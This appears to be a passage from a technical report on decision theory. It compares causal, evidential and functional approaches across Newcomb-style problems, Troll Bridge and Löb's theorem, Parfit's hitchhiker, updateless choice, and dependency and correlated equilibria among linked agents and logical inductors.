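Now suppose the seller approaches him on Monday, after making her prediction, and offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. On Monday he treats his later choice like any other uncertain event. He expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents, so he pays. He could have kept his 20 cents by refusing both offers, but he cannot commit on Monday to doing so.

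Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several replies:

- **Unpredictability.** A buyer whom nobody could predict would be safe, but the seller needs very little accuracy. If she is right 55 per cent of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes. The causal theorist values one of them at $1.05 or more, and it is worth about 95 cents. If he tosses a coin to choose, a seller who sees the toss can empty both boxes.
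- **Ratification.** He could insist on an act that still looks best once he knows he will choose it. No act here passes, because expecting to buy one box makes the other look better, and expecting to buy neither makes both look good.
- **Planning.** He could follow on Tuesday the plan he would have liked to commit to on Monday. This prevents the sure loss, but he still buys a box if Tuesday's sale is the only decision. It can also make his answer to Newcomb's problem depend on whether he made some trivial choice, such as eating a peppermint, before the predictor examined him.
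- **Several probabilities.** He could keep a range of probability distributions and judge each act by the least favourable. He would then decline both boxes and still take both in Newcomb's problem.

The last reply requires the fewest concessions, but it gives up the single probability for the twin's act that all the earlier calculations use. *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) defends a different reply to similar cases, that a causal theorist who dislikes risk can play safe. At even odds, a buyer declines the $3 box if losing $1 would hurt him more than gaining $2 would help. But a seller who is right 99 per cent of the time could offer $90 and still profit, and few people are cautious enough to refuse what looks like an even chance of winning $89 or losing $1.

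Causal theorists might instead refuse to judge a theory by sequences of choices. They defend taking both boxes on the ground that nobody should choose an act she knows to be worse for her than some identifiable alternative. According to *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Arif Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports its counterpart for sequences. Paying on Monday violates that counterpart. But Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a sequence of choices in which evidential decision theory predictably does worse. So a loss in one constructed case is weak evidence against a theory unless we can also identify the mistake that produced it. According to *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020), causal decision theory's mistake is to let outcomes the agent knows to be impossible influence her choice. A mismatch between exact copies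 is one such outcome.

PostCDT passes Demski's test in the simple twin dilemma, where setting the agent's act changes the twin's chance of cooperating exactly as conditioning on the act does. It fails in the smoking lesion problem with one copy. Even with corrected priors, setting the act to "smoke" gives the lesion a probability of 0.67, while conditioning on smoking gives 0.80, and a bookmaker could design a contract to exploit the difference.

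### Löb's theorem

If the betting argument succeeds, the simplest approach is to drop the separate supposition and just condition. Sam Eisenstat's Troll Bridge problem counts against this. It relies on Löb's theorem, which appeared earlier in connection with self-fulfilling proofs.

Let S be a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, and let □P be the sentence "S proves P". The theorem states that if S proves □P → P, then S proves P. One might expect S to prove □P → P for every P, since this only expresses that S is reliable about P. In fact, S proves it only for sentences it can prove anyway. The argument runs as follows:

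1. Construct a sentence K that S proves equivalent to "□K → P".
2. Reason within S and suppose □K. Then S proves □K → P. S can also check its own proofs, so it proves □K. It therefore proves P. This establishes □K → □P.
3. By assumption, □P → P, so □K → P.
4. That is K, so S has proved K.
5. S can check this proof, so it proves □K, and by line 3 it proves P.

If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P amounts to the claim that S is consistent. A consistent S therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* concludes that an agent who acts on her proofs has to trust her system without being able to prove within it that it deserves trust.

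### Troll Bridge

An agent can cross a bridge or stay where she is. Staying pays 0 and crossing pays 10, except that a troll blows up the bridge if her logic is inconsistent, and crossing then pays −10. She gives probability 0 to exactly those sentences that her logic S refutes, and she chooses by these rules:

- if crossing has probability 0, she crosses;
- if staying has probability 0, she stays;
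- otherwise, she conditions on each act and takes the one with the higher expected payoff, staying if they tie.

The first two rules are a chicken rule for probabilities. Let E be the sentence "if she crosses, she gets −10". S can reason about her as follows:

1. Suppose that S proves E.
2. Suppose also that she crosses.
3. By line 1, conditioning on crossing gives −10, which is worse than 0. She would have stayed under the third rule, so she must have crossed under the first.
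4. The first rule applies only if S refutes "she crosses". But S can verify that the rule then makes her cross, so S also proves that she crosses. S is therefore inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and she gets −10.
6. Dropping the supposition in line 2, E is true. S has now shown that □E → E.
7. By Löb's theorem, S proves E.

The agent therefore assigns probability 1 to getting −10 if she crosses, so she stays. If S is consistent, as we normally assume, she would have gotten 10 by crossing.

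She refuses to cross because conditioning on crossing raises the probability that S is inconsistent to 1, however low it was before. If she thought there was one chance in a thousand that S was inconsistent, and did not treat crossing as evidence about it, crossing would be worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98. Because she does treat it as evidence, she would stay even if the explosion left her only a millionth of a unit worse off than staying. As in the smoking lesion problem, she avoids a good act because it would be a sign of something wrong with her, but here it is a sign only because of her own reasoning.

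An agent who acts only on proofs has some excuse for not crossing, since she cannot prove that the bridge is safe, but an agent who uses probabilities should be able to take a small risk. Exploration does not help if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever she crosses to explore. An agent who uses a logical inductor might keep crossing for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until the inductor finds the proof and she stops.

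Demski distinguishes this from mere bad luck. A simple learner that does no logical reasoning will keep crossing if it starts out optimistic, because the troll never punishes its ordinary crossings. An agent whose probabilities strictly follow proofs fails Troll Bridge whatever she believes at the start. She could avoid failing by letting her probabilities follow proofs less strictly, but Demski objects that this problem is the only reason to do so. Otherwise, following proofs more closely improves her beliefs and protects her from losing bets.

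### Counterfactuals that match without following

Demski proposes keeping both expectations, requiring them to agree in real situations but letting them differ inside a proof. Suppose that the agent has a counterfactual expectation of 10 for crossing, which she does not calculate from her conditional probabilities. Line 1 of the proof in S assumes that S has proved E, which makes her conditional expectation −10 but need not change her counterfactual expectation. She can then cross because crossing looks good, so line 3 no longer shows that she used the first rule, and it does not follow that S is inconsistent. S therefore cannot prove □E → E, and Löb's theorem does not apply. Without a proof of E, her conditional expectation can also be 10, so the two expectations agree and a bookmaker cannot exploit a difference between them.

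The troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski answers that the troll would then punish everyone who doesn't choose as an evidential theorist does. Since evidential theorists don't cross, nobody should, and there is no longer a puzzle.

The proposal lies between two accounts of what a counterfactual is. On the inferential account, supposing an act means adding it to what one knows and seeing what follows, which leads to the proof above. On the subjective account, which Demski learned from Eisenstat, there may be no uniquely correct counterfactuals, just as the axioms of probability do not select one correct set of beliefs. The task is to find rules that separate coherent counterfactual beliefs from incoherent ones.

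A permissive theory has few such rules. It includes the axiom that C(X | a) and a together imply X, and any further axioms must be weak enough to allow taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The agent has no chicken rule and no forced exploration. She takes the act with the highest counterfactual expectation, and tries an unfamiliar act only when the information seems worth what she gives up to get it. This theory can pass Troll Bridge, but Demski rejects it because it permits the gaps he exploits with his bets.

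He favours a restrictive theory, with extra constraints that make the two expectations converge as the agent gets good feedback, but these constraints must not make them equal at every moment. In particular, an agent with a proof that an act implies X must not be required to accept that X would happen if she took the act, because the Troll Bridge argument would then apply again.

### What has not been constructed

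Demski had not found constraints that do this, and he illustrates the difficulty with a repeated Newcomb's problem. The small box holds $1, and a perfect predictor puts $10 in the large box if she expects the agent to take only the large box. Two traders in a logical inductor disagree about the counterfactuals. When the agent is equally likely to take one box or both, their estimates are as follows.

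| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical counterfactuals | 5 | 6 |
| Logical counterfactuals | 10 | 1 |

The second trader probably does not win money from the first, even though the logical estimate for whichever act the agent takes proves correct. Suppose she takes one box and gets $10. The counterfactual for one box moves to 10, as the axiom requires. The market must also price what she would have got from both boxes, and that price moves to 11 if physical counterfactuals dominate the market. She will never observe the result of taking both, so the second trader probably never recovers what it bet on 1.

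If the bets were conditional, the bookmaker would refund those on the untaken act, and the second trader would keep its winnings. Demski therefore suggests a contract that pays if both a and X occur, is refunded if a does not occur, and does not automatically rise in price when someone proves that a implies X. He calls this a radical departure from the usual definition of conditional probability as a ratio, and he had not worked out how to construct such contracts. Refunds also protected the rich trader in the 5-and-10 problem, and Demski expects an agent using these contracts to still need a chicken rule.

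Demski lists further work that would show whether any version succeeds, including a proof that the agent learns the right counterfactuals when no available act is catastrophic. In the comments, he discusses Troll Bridge with a proponent of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that uses sets of probability distributions instead of a single one. Demski finds it unclear how to pose the problem for infra-Bayesian agents, because they need not respect logic in the way it requires. The proponent suggests trying a version of the theory built for reasoning about proofs, but does not know what the result would be.

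Even a finished restrictive theory would not cover every decision problem that involves a predictor. Demski sets aside problems in which the agent's payoff depends on what she would have done after a different observation, and expects them to need some form of updateless choice.

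## Observations that depend on the decision being made

In a problem by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is dying in a desert. A driver who is very good at predicting what people do will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him once they arrive, and he cannot make her pay. In *Operationalizing FDT*, Hebbar gives the rescue a value of 1,000 and the payment a cost of 1. The hitchhiker is now in town and has to decide whether to pay.

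The driver decided by working out what the hitchhiker would do in this position. In a logical graph, her arrival is therefore an effect of the computation she is about to run, although it physically came first. Unlike the agent in the twin dilemma, who saw nothing before choosing, she has already seen the result her choice was supposed to influence.

Let r be the probability that the driver predicts correctly. While she is in the desert, being someone who pays has an expected value of 999r, and being someone who refuses has an expected value of 1,000(1 − r). Paying is better once r is slightly above one half, and at r = 0.99 the values are about 989 and 10. Once she is in town, paying leaves her with 999 and refusing leaves her with 1,000, so she refuses. An accurate driver foresees this and leaves people like her in the desert. With a perfect driver, she could not compare the two acts by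 conditioning, because being in town would prove that she pays, and refusing would have probability zero.

### Four ways to suppose a different output

In Pearl's graphs, everything downstream of a physical act (reachable from it by following arrows) lies in the future. The agent usually cannot have observed it yet, so it makes no difference whether an intervention keeps or discards what she knows about it. In a logical graph, she may already have observed something downstream of her decision, so the choice matters. Hebbar therefore separates the question of whether to cut the arrows into the agent's logical node from the question of whether to forget the observed values of everything downstream. Each of the four combinations ends by conditioning on the node having the chosen value.

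The table shows what they recommend in Parfit's hitchhiker and in logical XOR blackmail, the earlier case of an agent who has proved that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both.

| | Keep downstream values | Forget downstream values |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | Refuses the driver, keeps the $10 | Pays the driver, keeps the $10 |
| Leave incoming arrows | Refuses the driver, burns the $10 | Pays the driver, burns the $10 |

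Evidential decision theory leaves the arrows into the decision node in place and keeps the observed values. The hitchhiker therefore pays only if she forgets that she is in town, since supposing that her algorithm pays can then raise the probability of her rescue. In XOR blackmail, forgetting does not help the agent, because her death is not downstream of burning the money. She saves her $10 only if she cuts the arrows into the decision node.

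XOR blackmail descends from a problem by Soares and Fallenstein in which a researcher can predict the agent perfectly from her source code. He sends her a message if there is no scandal and he predicts that she will respond by paying him $100 million, or if there is a scandal and he predicts that she won't pay. The message explains both conditions but doesn't reveal which one holds. An agent who conditions on paying infers that there is no scandal, so she pays, although paying cannot undo a scandal.

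Suppose a scandal has a probability of 1 per cent. An agent who would pay receives the message in the 99 per cent of cases without a scandal, and pays every time, while an agent who would refuse receives it only when there is a scandal. Scandals are equally likely for both agents, so the one who would pay loses an extra $99 million on average.

The logical version replaces the message with a proof, and Hebbar is unsure that anyone could be in that position. An agent who never updates on observations, as *Operationalizing FDT* recommends for other reasons, could not reach it by trusting a message. It is also hard to see how she could prove the claim by logic alone unless burning the money really did influence her death. One option is therefore to reject the case, although Hebbar mentions a possible view on which the right answer should not depend on whether a case is impossible. If we accept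 the case, we could burn the money on evidential grounds. We could also refuse because burning it doesn't prevent death, or because, before finding the proof, we would have wanted to commit to refusing. Hebbar's best guess at a full theory is to cut the arrows and forget the downstream values, but Hebbar leaves open the option of not cutting them.

### Transparent Newcomb and updateless choice

Transparent Newcomb has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. Both boxes are see-through, and the predictor put the million in the second box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The agent sees the million and can take one box or both.

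In the original problem, the agent's act is evidence about what is in the box, through her decision rule and the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues show that conditioning on the visible contents blocks this path. Once the agent knows that the box is full, her act provides no further evidence about it. Taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000, so both evidential and causal agents take two. Conditioning on an agreement node has the opposite effect, because observing a common effect makes its causes dependent, whereas observing the middle of a chain makes its ends independent.

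Schwarz considers taking both boxes the rational choice here because it guarantees an extra $1,000. He grants that almost everyone who takes one box gets $1 million, while most who take both get $1,000.

An agent who could bind herself before the prediction would promise to take only one box if she sees the million. Updateless choice means acting as she would have wanted to bind herself to act, even if she never made the promise. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* turns this into a single general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. In a causal graph, before observing anything, the agent compares the expected payoffs of rules that map each observation to an act. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about what the agent would do on seeing the million, the four possible rules have the following values.

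| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $990,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | $990,010 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $11,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $10,010 |

MacDermott and colleagues stress that the agent must both choose a rule instead of an act and stop conditioning on what she sees. If she compared rules but still conditioned on the full box, rules for taking both boxes when she sees the million would come out $1,000 ahead. As in the original problem, she does not need logical arrows to reach the one-box answer, so an updateless causal theorist takes one box. A functional theorist who updated on the full box would take both.

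### Predictions that the agent can falsify

The rule in the last row of the table makes some versions of the problem inconsistent. Suppose the predictor fills the box if and only if she predicts that the agent will in fact take one box, and the agent takes one box if and only if it is empty. If she predicts one box, she fills it and the agent takes both. If she predicts both, she leaves it empty and the agent takes one. Her prediction is wrong either way, so a description of the problem that assumes she is accurate contradicts itself.

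MacDermott and colleagues attribute one solution to Meacham, which is to ban such rules, but they prefer to have the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a particular observation, such as a full box. She can then be right even about the contrary agent. She foresees that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the million, so she leaves the box empty, and the agent takes only that box and gets nothing.

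More generally, MacDermott and colleagues say that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule rather than on her decision. The graph then has no cycles, and a modeller can combine any probabilities for the prediction given the rule with any probabilities for the decision given the prediction. The problem arises even without causal claims, since the contrary agent also falsifies the purely statistical claim that the box is full 99 per cent of the time when she takes one box and empty 99 per cent of the time when she takes both.

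Parfit's hitchhiker meets this standard if the driver predicts what the hitchhiker would do if she found herself in town. She cannot prove him wrong while she is still in the desert.

### Near-cycles and a look-up table

PostCDT sets the act and then conditions on fixed agreement nodes, and it runs into a similar cycle. The commenter who interpreted those nodes as logical facts found that PostCDT falls short in transparent Newcomb and Parfit's hitchhiker. The shortfall shrinks as the number of linked copies grows.

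The commenter attributes the problem to something that is almost a cycle in the graph. If the agent treats her own act as a cause of logical facts and everyone else's acts as effects of them, the graphs for the twin dilemma and the original Newcomb's problem have no cycles. In the hitchhiker's case, the arrows run from her act to the logical fact about her program, then to the driver's decision, to her arrival, and, because she can see where she is, back to her act.

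The proposed remedy makes the agent updateless about the loop and nothing else:

1. Find the parents of the act that depend on the act through logical links.
2. Instead of conditioning on their values and choosing an act, choose a look-up table that lists an act for every combination of those values.
3. Condition on the act's other parents as usual.
4. To value a table, treat everything on the loop as undetermined, except that the act follows the table.

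The commenter compares this to time travel in which the agent picks the most desirable loop. The hitchhiker would treat her arrival as not yet settled, but would still update on anything she knows that doesn't depend on her choice.

A table also lets her respond to what she sees. If she instead had one node for her choice and forgot the observation, she would have to do the same thing in transparent Newcomb whether the box was full or empty. She would take one box in both cases and lose the $10 advantage of the rule in the second row.

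### A fact the agent has already computed

To compare tables, the agent needs probabilities that do not yet include the observation. If she has observed a coin toss, she can go back to the probabilities she had before it. If she has instead computed a fact, she may have no such probabilities to go back to, which is the second obstacle in Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*.

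In his example, the agent can again take 5 or 10. She knows a hidden bit b, which is 0 or 1, while a much more powerful predictor considers the two values equally likely. If b is 1, she gets a large extra reward if the predictor thinks she would take 5 if b were 0. The predictor knows exactly what she would do given either value of b. If the extra reward is 100, her possible rules have these payoffs.

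| Takes if b = 0 | Takes if b = 1 | Payoff if b = 0 | Payoff if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

An agent who knows b takes 10 whether b is 0 or 1. If b is 0, there is no reward to earn, so she has no reason to give up 5. If b is 1, the reward depends on what she would have done if b were 0, and she cannot change that now. She averages 10 when she could have averaged 57.5. Poor predictions do not cause this loss, because this predictor can even foresee when she will explore.

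Garrabrant thinks that such cases are common. Someone without a secret may put up with some awkwardness to act as she would if she had one, so that her behaviour does not reveal when she does have one. Poker players face the same problem with their hands. An agent who had not yet learned b, but knew that she would take 10 whatever its value, might want to commit herself to taking 5 if b turned out to be 0. She would then be choosing to replace her decision theory, which Garrabrant calls a failure of reflective stability.

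A Bayesian agent could solve this by returning to her prior for b and choosing the rule in the second row. An agent who uses a logical inductor has no such prior. She could use the market's prices from an earlier day, but those prices would also omit everything else she has computed since. Early exploration had the same problem in Nisan's $501,000 example.

Forgetting downstream values does not help either, because b is not an effect of the agent's choice. The intervention in *Operationalizing FDT* has a similar limit. It is enough to make the agent pay in Parfit's hitchhiker, but in logical counterfactual mugging, a relative of Garrabrant's problem, she pays only if she also separately commits to choosing as if she had not computed the relevant fact.

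### Forgetting erases the agreement node

The following argument is original to this report. A logical node is upstream of everything that depends on it, but an agreement node is downstream of the act. An agent who forgets the value of every node downstream of her act therefore also forgets that her choice and her twin's agree. In the twin dilemma, her twin then cooperates with probability q whatever she does, so she defects.

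The hitchhiker does no better. Suppose an agreement node with an error rate of 0.05 links her act to the driver's simulation of it. The simulation starts out equally likely to pay or refuse, and the driver rescues her if it pays. Her arrival is downstream of the simulation but not of her act. If she forgets only what is downstream of her act, she forgets the agreement and remembers her arrival, so she refuses. If she remembers both, she still refuses, because her arrival has already settled what the simulation did.

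She pays only if she conditions on the agreement but not on the arrival. Paying is then worth 0.95 × 999, or about 949, and refusing is worth 0.05 × 1,000, or 50.

The choice of encoding also changes the answer in logical XOR blackmail. If the agent draws an arrow from death to her act, she saves her $10 by cutting that arrow, which fits Hebbar's verdicts. If she instead draws the proof as a disagreement node with arrows from both burning and death, cutting the arrows into her act doesn't help, and she has to forget the node to save her money.

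One repair is to treat the agreement as part of the model instead of as an observation, and to trace dependence through agreement nodes as well as along arrows when deciding what to forget. The commenter's search for parents that depend on the act through logical links is a rule of this kind. Such a rule requires a reason to treat the agreement differently from the arrival. The agent has a reason if she knows that the choices match because she compared the two programs, since she would still know it if she supposed a different output, but not if she knows it only because someone saw both choices and told her. A logical node or a constraint avoids the problem because neither is a downstream observation that she could forget.

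### Foreknowledge in causal decision theory

On a physical graph, the hitchhiker's arrival is ordinary evidence about the past. Her choice did not cause it, so a causal theorist conditions on it and refuses to pay. Causal theorists face a closer counterpart of the problem when someone can learn the effects of a physical act before performing it. Gallow studies this case using an imaginary oracle who sees future events and reports them accurately.

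In one of his cases, two gifts lie under a tree, one for the agent and one for her sister. One gift contains a toy and the other contains coal. The agent will put a sticker on one of them, and the oracle tells her that the gift with the sticker contains the toy. The oracle's report is a common effect of where Santa put the toy and where the agent puts the sticker, much like an agreement node fixed at 1.

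In standard causal decision theory, the agent conditions on the report and then supposes an act. If she initially thinks all four combinations equally likely, her own gift contains the toy with probability 1/2 wherever she puts the sticker, so she has no reason to prefer either gift. In Christopher Hitchcock's rival theory, she supposes the act first and then conditions on the report. The probability that she gets the toy is then 1 if she puts the sticker on her own gift and 0 if she puts it on her sister's. PostCDT uses Hitchcock's order, with the agreement node in place of the report. Gallow shows that the order matters only if the agent has evidence about something downstream of her act.

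Gallow sides with the standard theory. The agent can control what she should believe about the toy, but not where it is. If the sister instead had to pay $90 to put the sticker on her own gift, anyone who could see inside the gifts would think she was wasting her money, whichever gift held the toy.

This test is less convincing for twins who share a program. An observer who has seen the twin cooperate can say that the agent would gain 2 by defecting, but this assumes that the same program returns different outputs on two machines, which functional decision theorists reject. There is no comparable link between Santa and the sticker.

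Gallow also argues that an agent should not always hold foreknowledge fixed. Suppose she can take $1 or $100, and the oracle says that she will take the $1. She should still take the $100, and as she does so she should come to doubt the report or her memory of it. Stern's theory holds foreknowledge fixed while supposing each act. If the oracle says only that she will be $100 richer in ten minutes, then taking $1 and taking $100 are equally good under this theory, so it permits her to take the $1. Gallow's answer resembles forgetting a downstream value, but his agent gives up the report only when her deliberation provides evidence against it.

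Otherwise Gallow keeps the report, and his advice can then depend on what the agent expects to do. A pauper about to go into battle has a 10 per cent chance of surviving without armour and a 90 per cent chance with it. Armour would cost him his life savings. He values his savings at 1 and his life at 10. The oracle tells him he will survive. If c is his probability of buying the armour, Gallow values buying it at 9 + c and not buying it at 11 − 9c, so the pauper should buy it if c is above 1/5. If he is going to buy it, he should think it will probably save his life.

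Gallow considers this dependence on c an old flaw in causal decision theory, one that also appears when a traveller tries to avoid Death without any foreknowledge. Hitchcock's order of calculation, in which the pauper supposes each act and then conditions on surviving, removes the dependence. But it makes buying the armour worth 10 and not buying it worth 11, so he goes into battle without it.

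## Several agents or copies relying on the same link

An agent who relies on a link is rarely the only one to do so. A twin running the same program has the same beliefs about the link and acts on them in the same way. A belief that would serve one agent well can become false because everyone who holds it acts on it.

This happens in the game of Chicken, where each driver gets 3 if both swerve and 0 if both dare, and a driver who dares alone gets 4 while the other gets 1. When both drivers run the same deterministic program on the same input, their choices always match. If the program predicts that their choices will differ, both dare and crash, which makes the prediction false, as in the earlier postCDT example. If it predicts that their choices will match, both swerve, which makes the prediction true. A program that learned from past rounds would eventually stop predicting different choices,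 because each crash would be another case of matching choices.

Identical programs can act differently if each tosses its own coin, but only some of the time. If each driver swerves with probability s, each expects 3s² + 1 × s(1 − s) + 4 × s(1 − s) = 5s − 2s². This increases up to s = 1, so the drivers do best by always swerving. If daring alone were worth 8 instead of 4, they would do best at s = 3/4, where each expects about 3.4. They could average 4.5 by taking turns, but only if something distinguished them from each other.

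### Correlated and dependency equilibria

An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that no player has a reason to depart from if everyone expects it. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard kind, the players choose independently. Two other kinds allow their choices to depend on each other. Let p be a joint probability distribution over the players' acts, p(b | a) the probability that the other player does b given that the agent does a, and u(a, b) the agent's payoff.

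For a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced, imagine a mediator who draws a pair of acts from p and tells each player only her own part. No player gains by departing from the act she hears. For every act a that the mediator sometimes recommends, and every alternative a′, summing over b,

Σ p(b | a) u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a) u(a′, b).

Spohn (2003), in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, changes one term. In a dependency equilibrium, every act that a player takes with positive probability maximises her expected payoff conditional on that act:

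Σ p(b | a) u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a′) u(a′, b).

On the right-hand side of the first condition, the agent supposes a different act but keeps the probabilities that went with the recommended one, as a causal theorist would. On the right-hand side of the second, the probabilities change with the act, as they do for an evidential theorist.

In the twin dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so joint defection is the only correlated equilibrium. But there are many dependency equilibria, which Spohn works out for slightly different payoffs. With the payoffs used here, there is a symmetric dependency equilibrium for every probability c that a player cooperates. In that equilibrium, each player cooperates with probability (1 + 3c)/(3 + c) given that the other cooperates, and 2c/(3 + c) given that the other defects.

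| Each cooperates (c) | Other cooperates if she does | Other cooperates if she defects | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 2.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 2.85 |

In each row, cooperating and defecting have the same conditional payoff. *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2*, a 2025 paper on software for computing equilibria, describes this indifference as characteristic of dependency equilibria in which players take all their acts with positive probability. This limits which links can last. Twins who match with probability 0.9 and are equally likely to do either act are not in equilibrium, because cooperating is worth more to them than defecting. Once they act on that difference, both always cooperate and are no longer uncertain about what they will do. At c = 1/2, they can stay undecided only if they match with probability 5/7, the threshold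 found earlier.

Joint cooperation is also a dependency equilibrium, but the probability of the other player's action given defection is then 0/0. Spohn's official definition therefore requires a sequence of distributions that give every outcome positive probability, approach the equilibrium, and satisfy the inequality in the limit. Joint cooperation meets this definition if the rare defections in the sequence nearly always occur together, because a defector then expects a payoff of about 1, compared with about 5 if the defections are independent. Only one suitable sequence is needed, so meeting the definition shows that belief in the link is consistent with joint cooperation but gives the players no reason to hold that belief. The belief can't be tested against their behaviour either, because nobody defects.

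In *Dependency equilibria*, Portakal and Windisch (2024) loosen the definition further by letting the approaching sequence contain numbers that are not probabilities. This makes every Nash equilibrium a dependency equilibrium in typical games. In their prisoner's dilemma, a lone cooperator loses 10 and joint defectors lose 5 each. Their list of equilibria includes the two outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects. If the numbers had to be probabilities, that cooperator would expect to lose at most 5 by defecting, so she would have a reason to switch whatever she believed about the link.

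A dependency equilibrium seems to require each act to cause the other, which would be a causal loop. Spohn replies that leaving a common cause out of a causal graph can make one of its effects look like a cause of the other. If the players' states of mind when they decide have a common source, the loop appears only because the graph omits that source. Like his intention nodes, this reply requires a real causal connection, in this case between the players' states of mind.

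In Chicken, the two kinds of equilibrium rely on different links. Suppose a traffic light shows "swerve" to one driver and "dare" to the other, chosen at random. Following the light is a correlated equilibrium worth 2.5 to each driver on average, because a driver who sees "swerve" knows that the other will dare, and 1 is better than 0. It is not a dependency equilibrium of the two acts, because a driver gets 4 conditional on daring and only 1 conditional on swerving. An agent who conditioned on her act alone would therefore always dare. This would be a mistake because, once she conditions on the light, daring is no longer evidence that the other driver will swerve.

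If both drivers get the same payoff, the most each can get is 8/3 in a correlated equilibrium and 3 in a dependency equilibrium, in which both always swerve. It is not an equilibrium of either kind for both to dare, because a driver gets at least 1 by swerving.

With more than two players, some may be linked and others not. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) studies equilibria intermediate between Nash's and Spohn's, in which an undirected graph of the players determines which dependences the joint distribution may contain. For twins and a stranger, the graph would connect the twins to each other but not to the stranger.

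### What logical inductors learn from playing each other

Players who do not begin with a belief about a link have to learn one by playing. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* argues that logical inductors of similar strength, playing the same game repeatedly, approach a correlated equilibrium of the single game. The proof adapts one from a 1997 paper, *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives probability 0.7 happen 70 per cent of the time, and so on for other probabilities. The argument runs as follows:

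1. Sort the rounds into groups according to the prices that the agent's market gave to the possible outcomes. The groups have blurred edges, because traders can use only continuous strategies.
2. The market is calibrated, so the frequencies within each group come close to its prices.
3. Within a group, the agent almost never takes an act that the prices there make inferior.
4. The rounds in which she takes act a therefore come almost entirely from groups whose forecasts make a a best reply. If a is a best reply to each of several forecasts, it is also a best reply to their average.
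5. Over all the rounds in which she takes a, it is then a best reply to what her opponents actually did. If this holds for every act and every player, they are at a correlated equilibrium.

The frequencies may never settle on one value, so the result covers only the values that they keep coming close to.

Step 4 needs the assumption that, in the limit, conditioning on her own act does not change the agent's probabilities for her opponents' acts. The post calls this "no subjective dependencies". The agent compares her acts by conditioning on each one, whereas correlated equilibrium compares them with the opponents' acts held fixed. Under this assumption, the two comparisons agree.

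For linked twins, the assumption removes the link and leaves them both defecting, which is the only correlated equilibrium of their game. A commenter asked whether anyone could prove the assumption in a non-trivial case, such as perfectly symmetric players. Exploration may make the assumption hold, as in Garrabrant's prisoner's dilemma, but not if the twins explore in the same rounds, so similar strength alone does not guarantee it.

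The assumption also fails when one inductor is much stronger than the other. Suppose the weaker player gets 1 if the two players' coins differ, 0.1 if both show heads, and 0 if both show tails. The stronger player wants the coins to match and can predict everything except the weaker player's exploration. If neither could predict the other, the weaker player could get about 0.53 by mixing heads and tails. Against the stronger player, it almost always plays heads and gets 0.1.

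That is not a correlated equilibrium, because an agent who took the opponent's heads as fixed would switch to tails and get 1. But in the weaker player's experience, the opponent has usually predicted tails when it plays tails, and exploration makes the opponent guess wrong just often enough that tails is also worth about 0.1. The weaker player therefore thinks the opponent plays tails about nine times in ten if it plays tails itself, and almost never if it plays heads.

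The post also sketches how two inductors could learn to disagree in Chicken. A rich trader in the first driver's market makes swerving look bad on even-numbered days, and one in the second driver's market does so on odd-numbered days. Each driver learns to swerve on the days when the other dares. The pattern would probably continue after the traders run out of money, because a driver who explores by daring on the wrong day crashes. The drivers choose different actions every day and, with the payoffs used here, average 2.5 each. The post offers no proof, but the example shows how an initial difference between the markets, which the identical drivers lacked, lets the drivers use the calendar to coordinate.

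*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies learners who keep such dependences instead of assuming them away. An embedded Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to whole universes, each of which includes the agent herself. She predicts her own acts as well as her observations, so her act can be evidence about another player's, and copies of such an agent can cooperate in the twin dilemma.

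The paper distinguishes two equilibria, which draw on Spohn's. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best given the true similarities between the agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each policy only has to be best given what that agent believes about those similarities. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come arbitrarily close to the subjective kind if each gives the true universe a positive probability from the start. But spurious conditionals remain possible, so an agent could presumably keep defecting because of a false belief about what her cooperation would show.

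They also explain why such an agent would expect links. If she assigns higher probability to simpler universes, she should expect her policy and her environment to share information, because a universe with similar agents has a shorter description. This argument, like the measure based on shared proofs, does not determine the direction of the link.

### The best-of-3 problem

A causal agent can do badly when there are three copies of her, even though all the copies want the same thing. In a problem from *Operationalizing FDT*, someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances, and each copy can press a button. The agent gets $1,000 if at least two copies press, and loses $1 for every press. If all three press, she gains $997.

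A causal agent who takes the other two copies' acts as fixed will not press. If neither of them presses, she wastes her $1, and if both do, they earn the prize without her. Her press would matter only if exactly one of the others pressed, which cannot happen because the copies are identical and deterministic. In a variant, the only charge is a $1 penalty if exactly one copy presses. This penalty deters an agent who expects her copies not to press, even though none of them could incur it. A logical node, a perfectly reliable agreement node or a constraint excludes the mixed cases, in which some copies press and others do not, so an agent who uses any of them presses.

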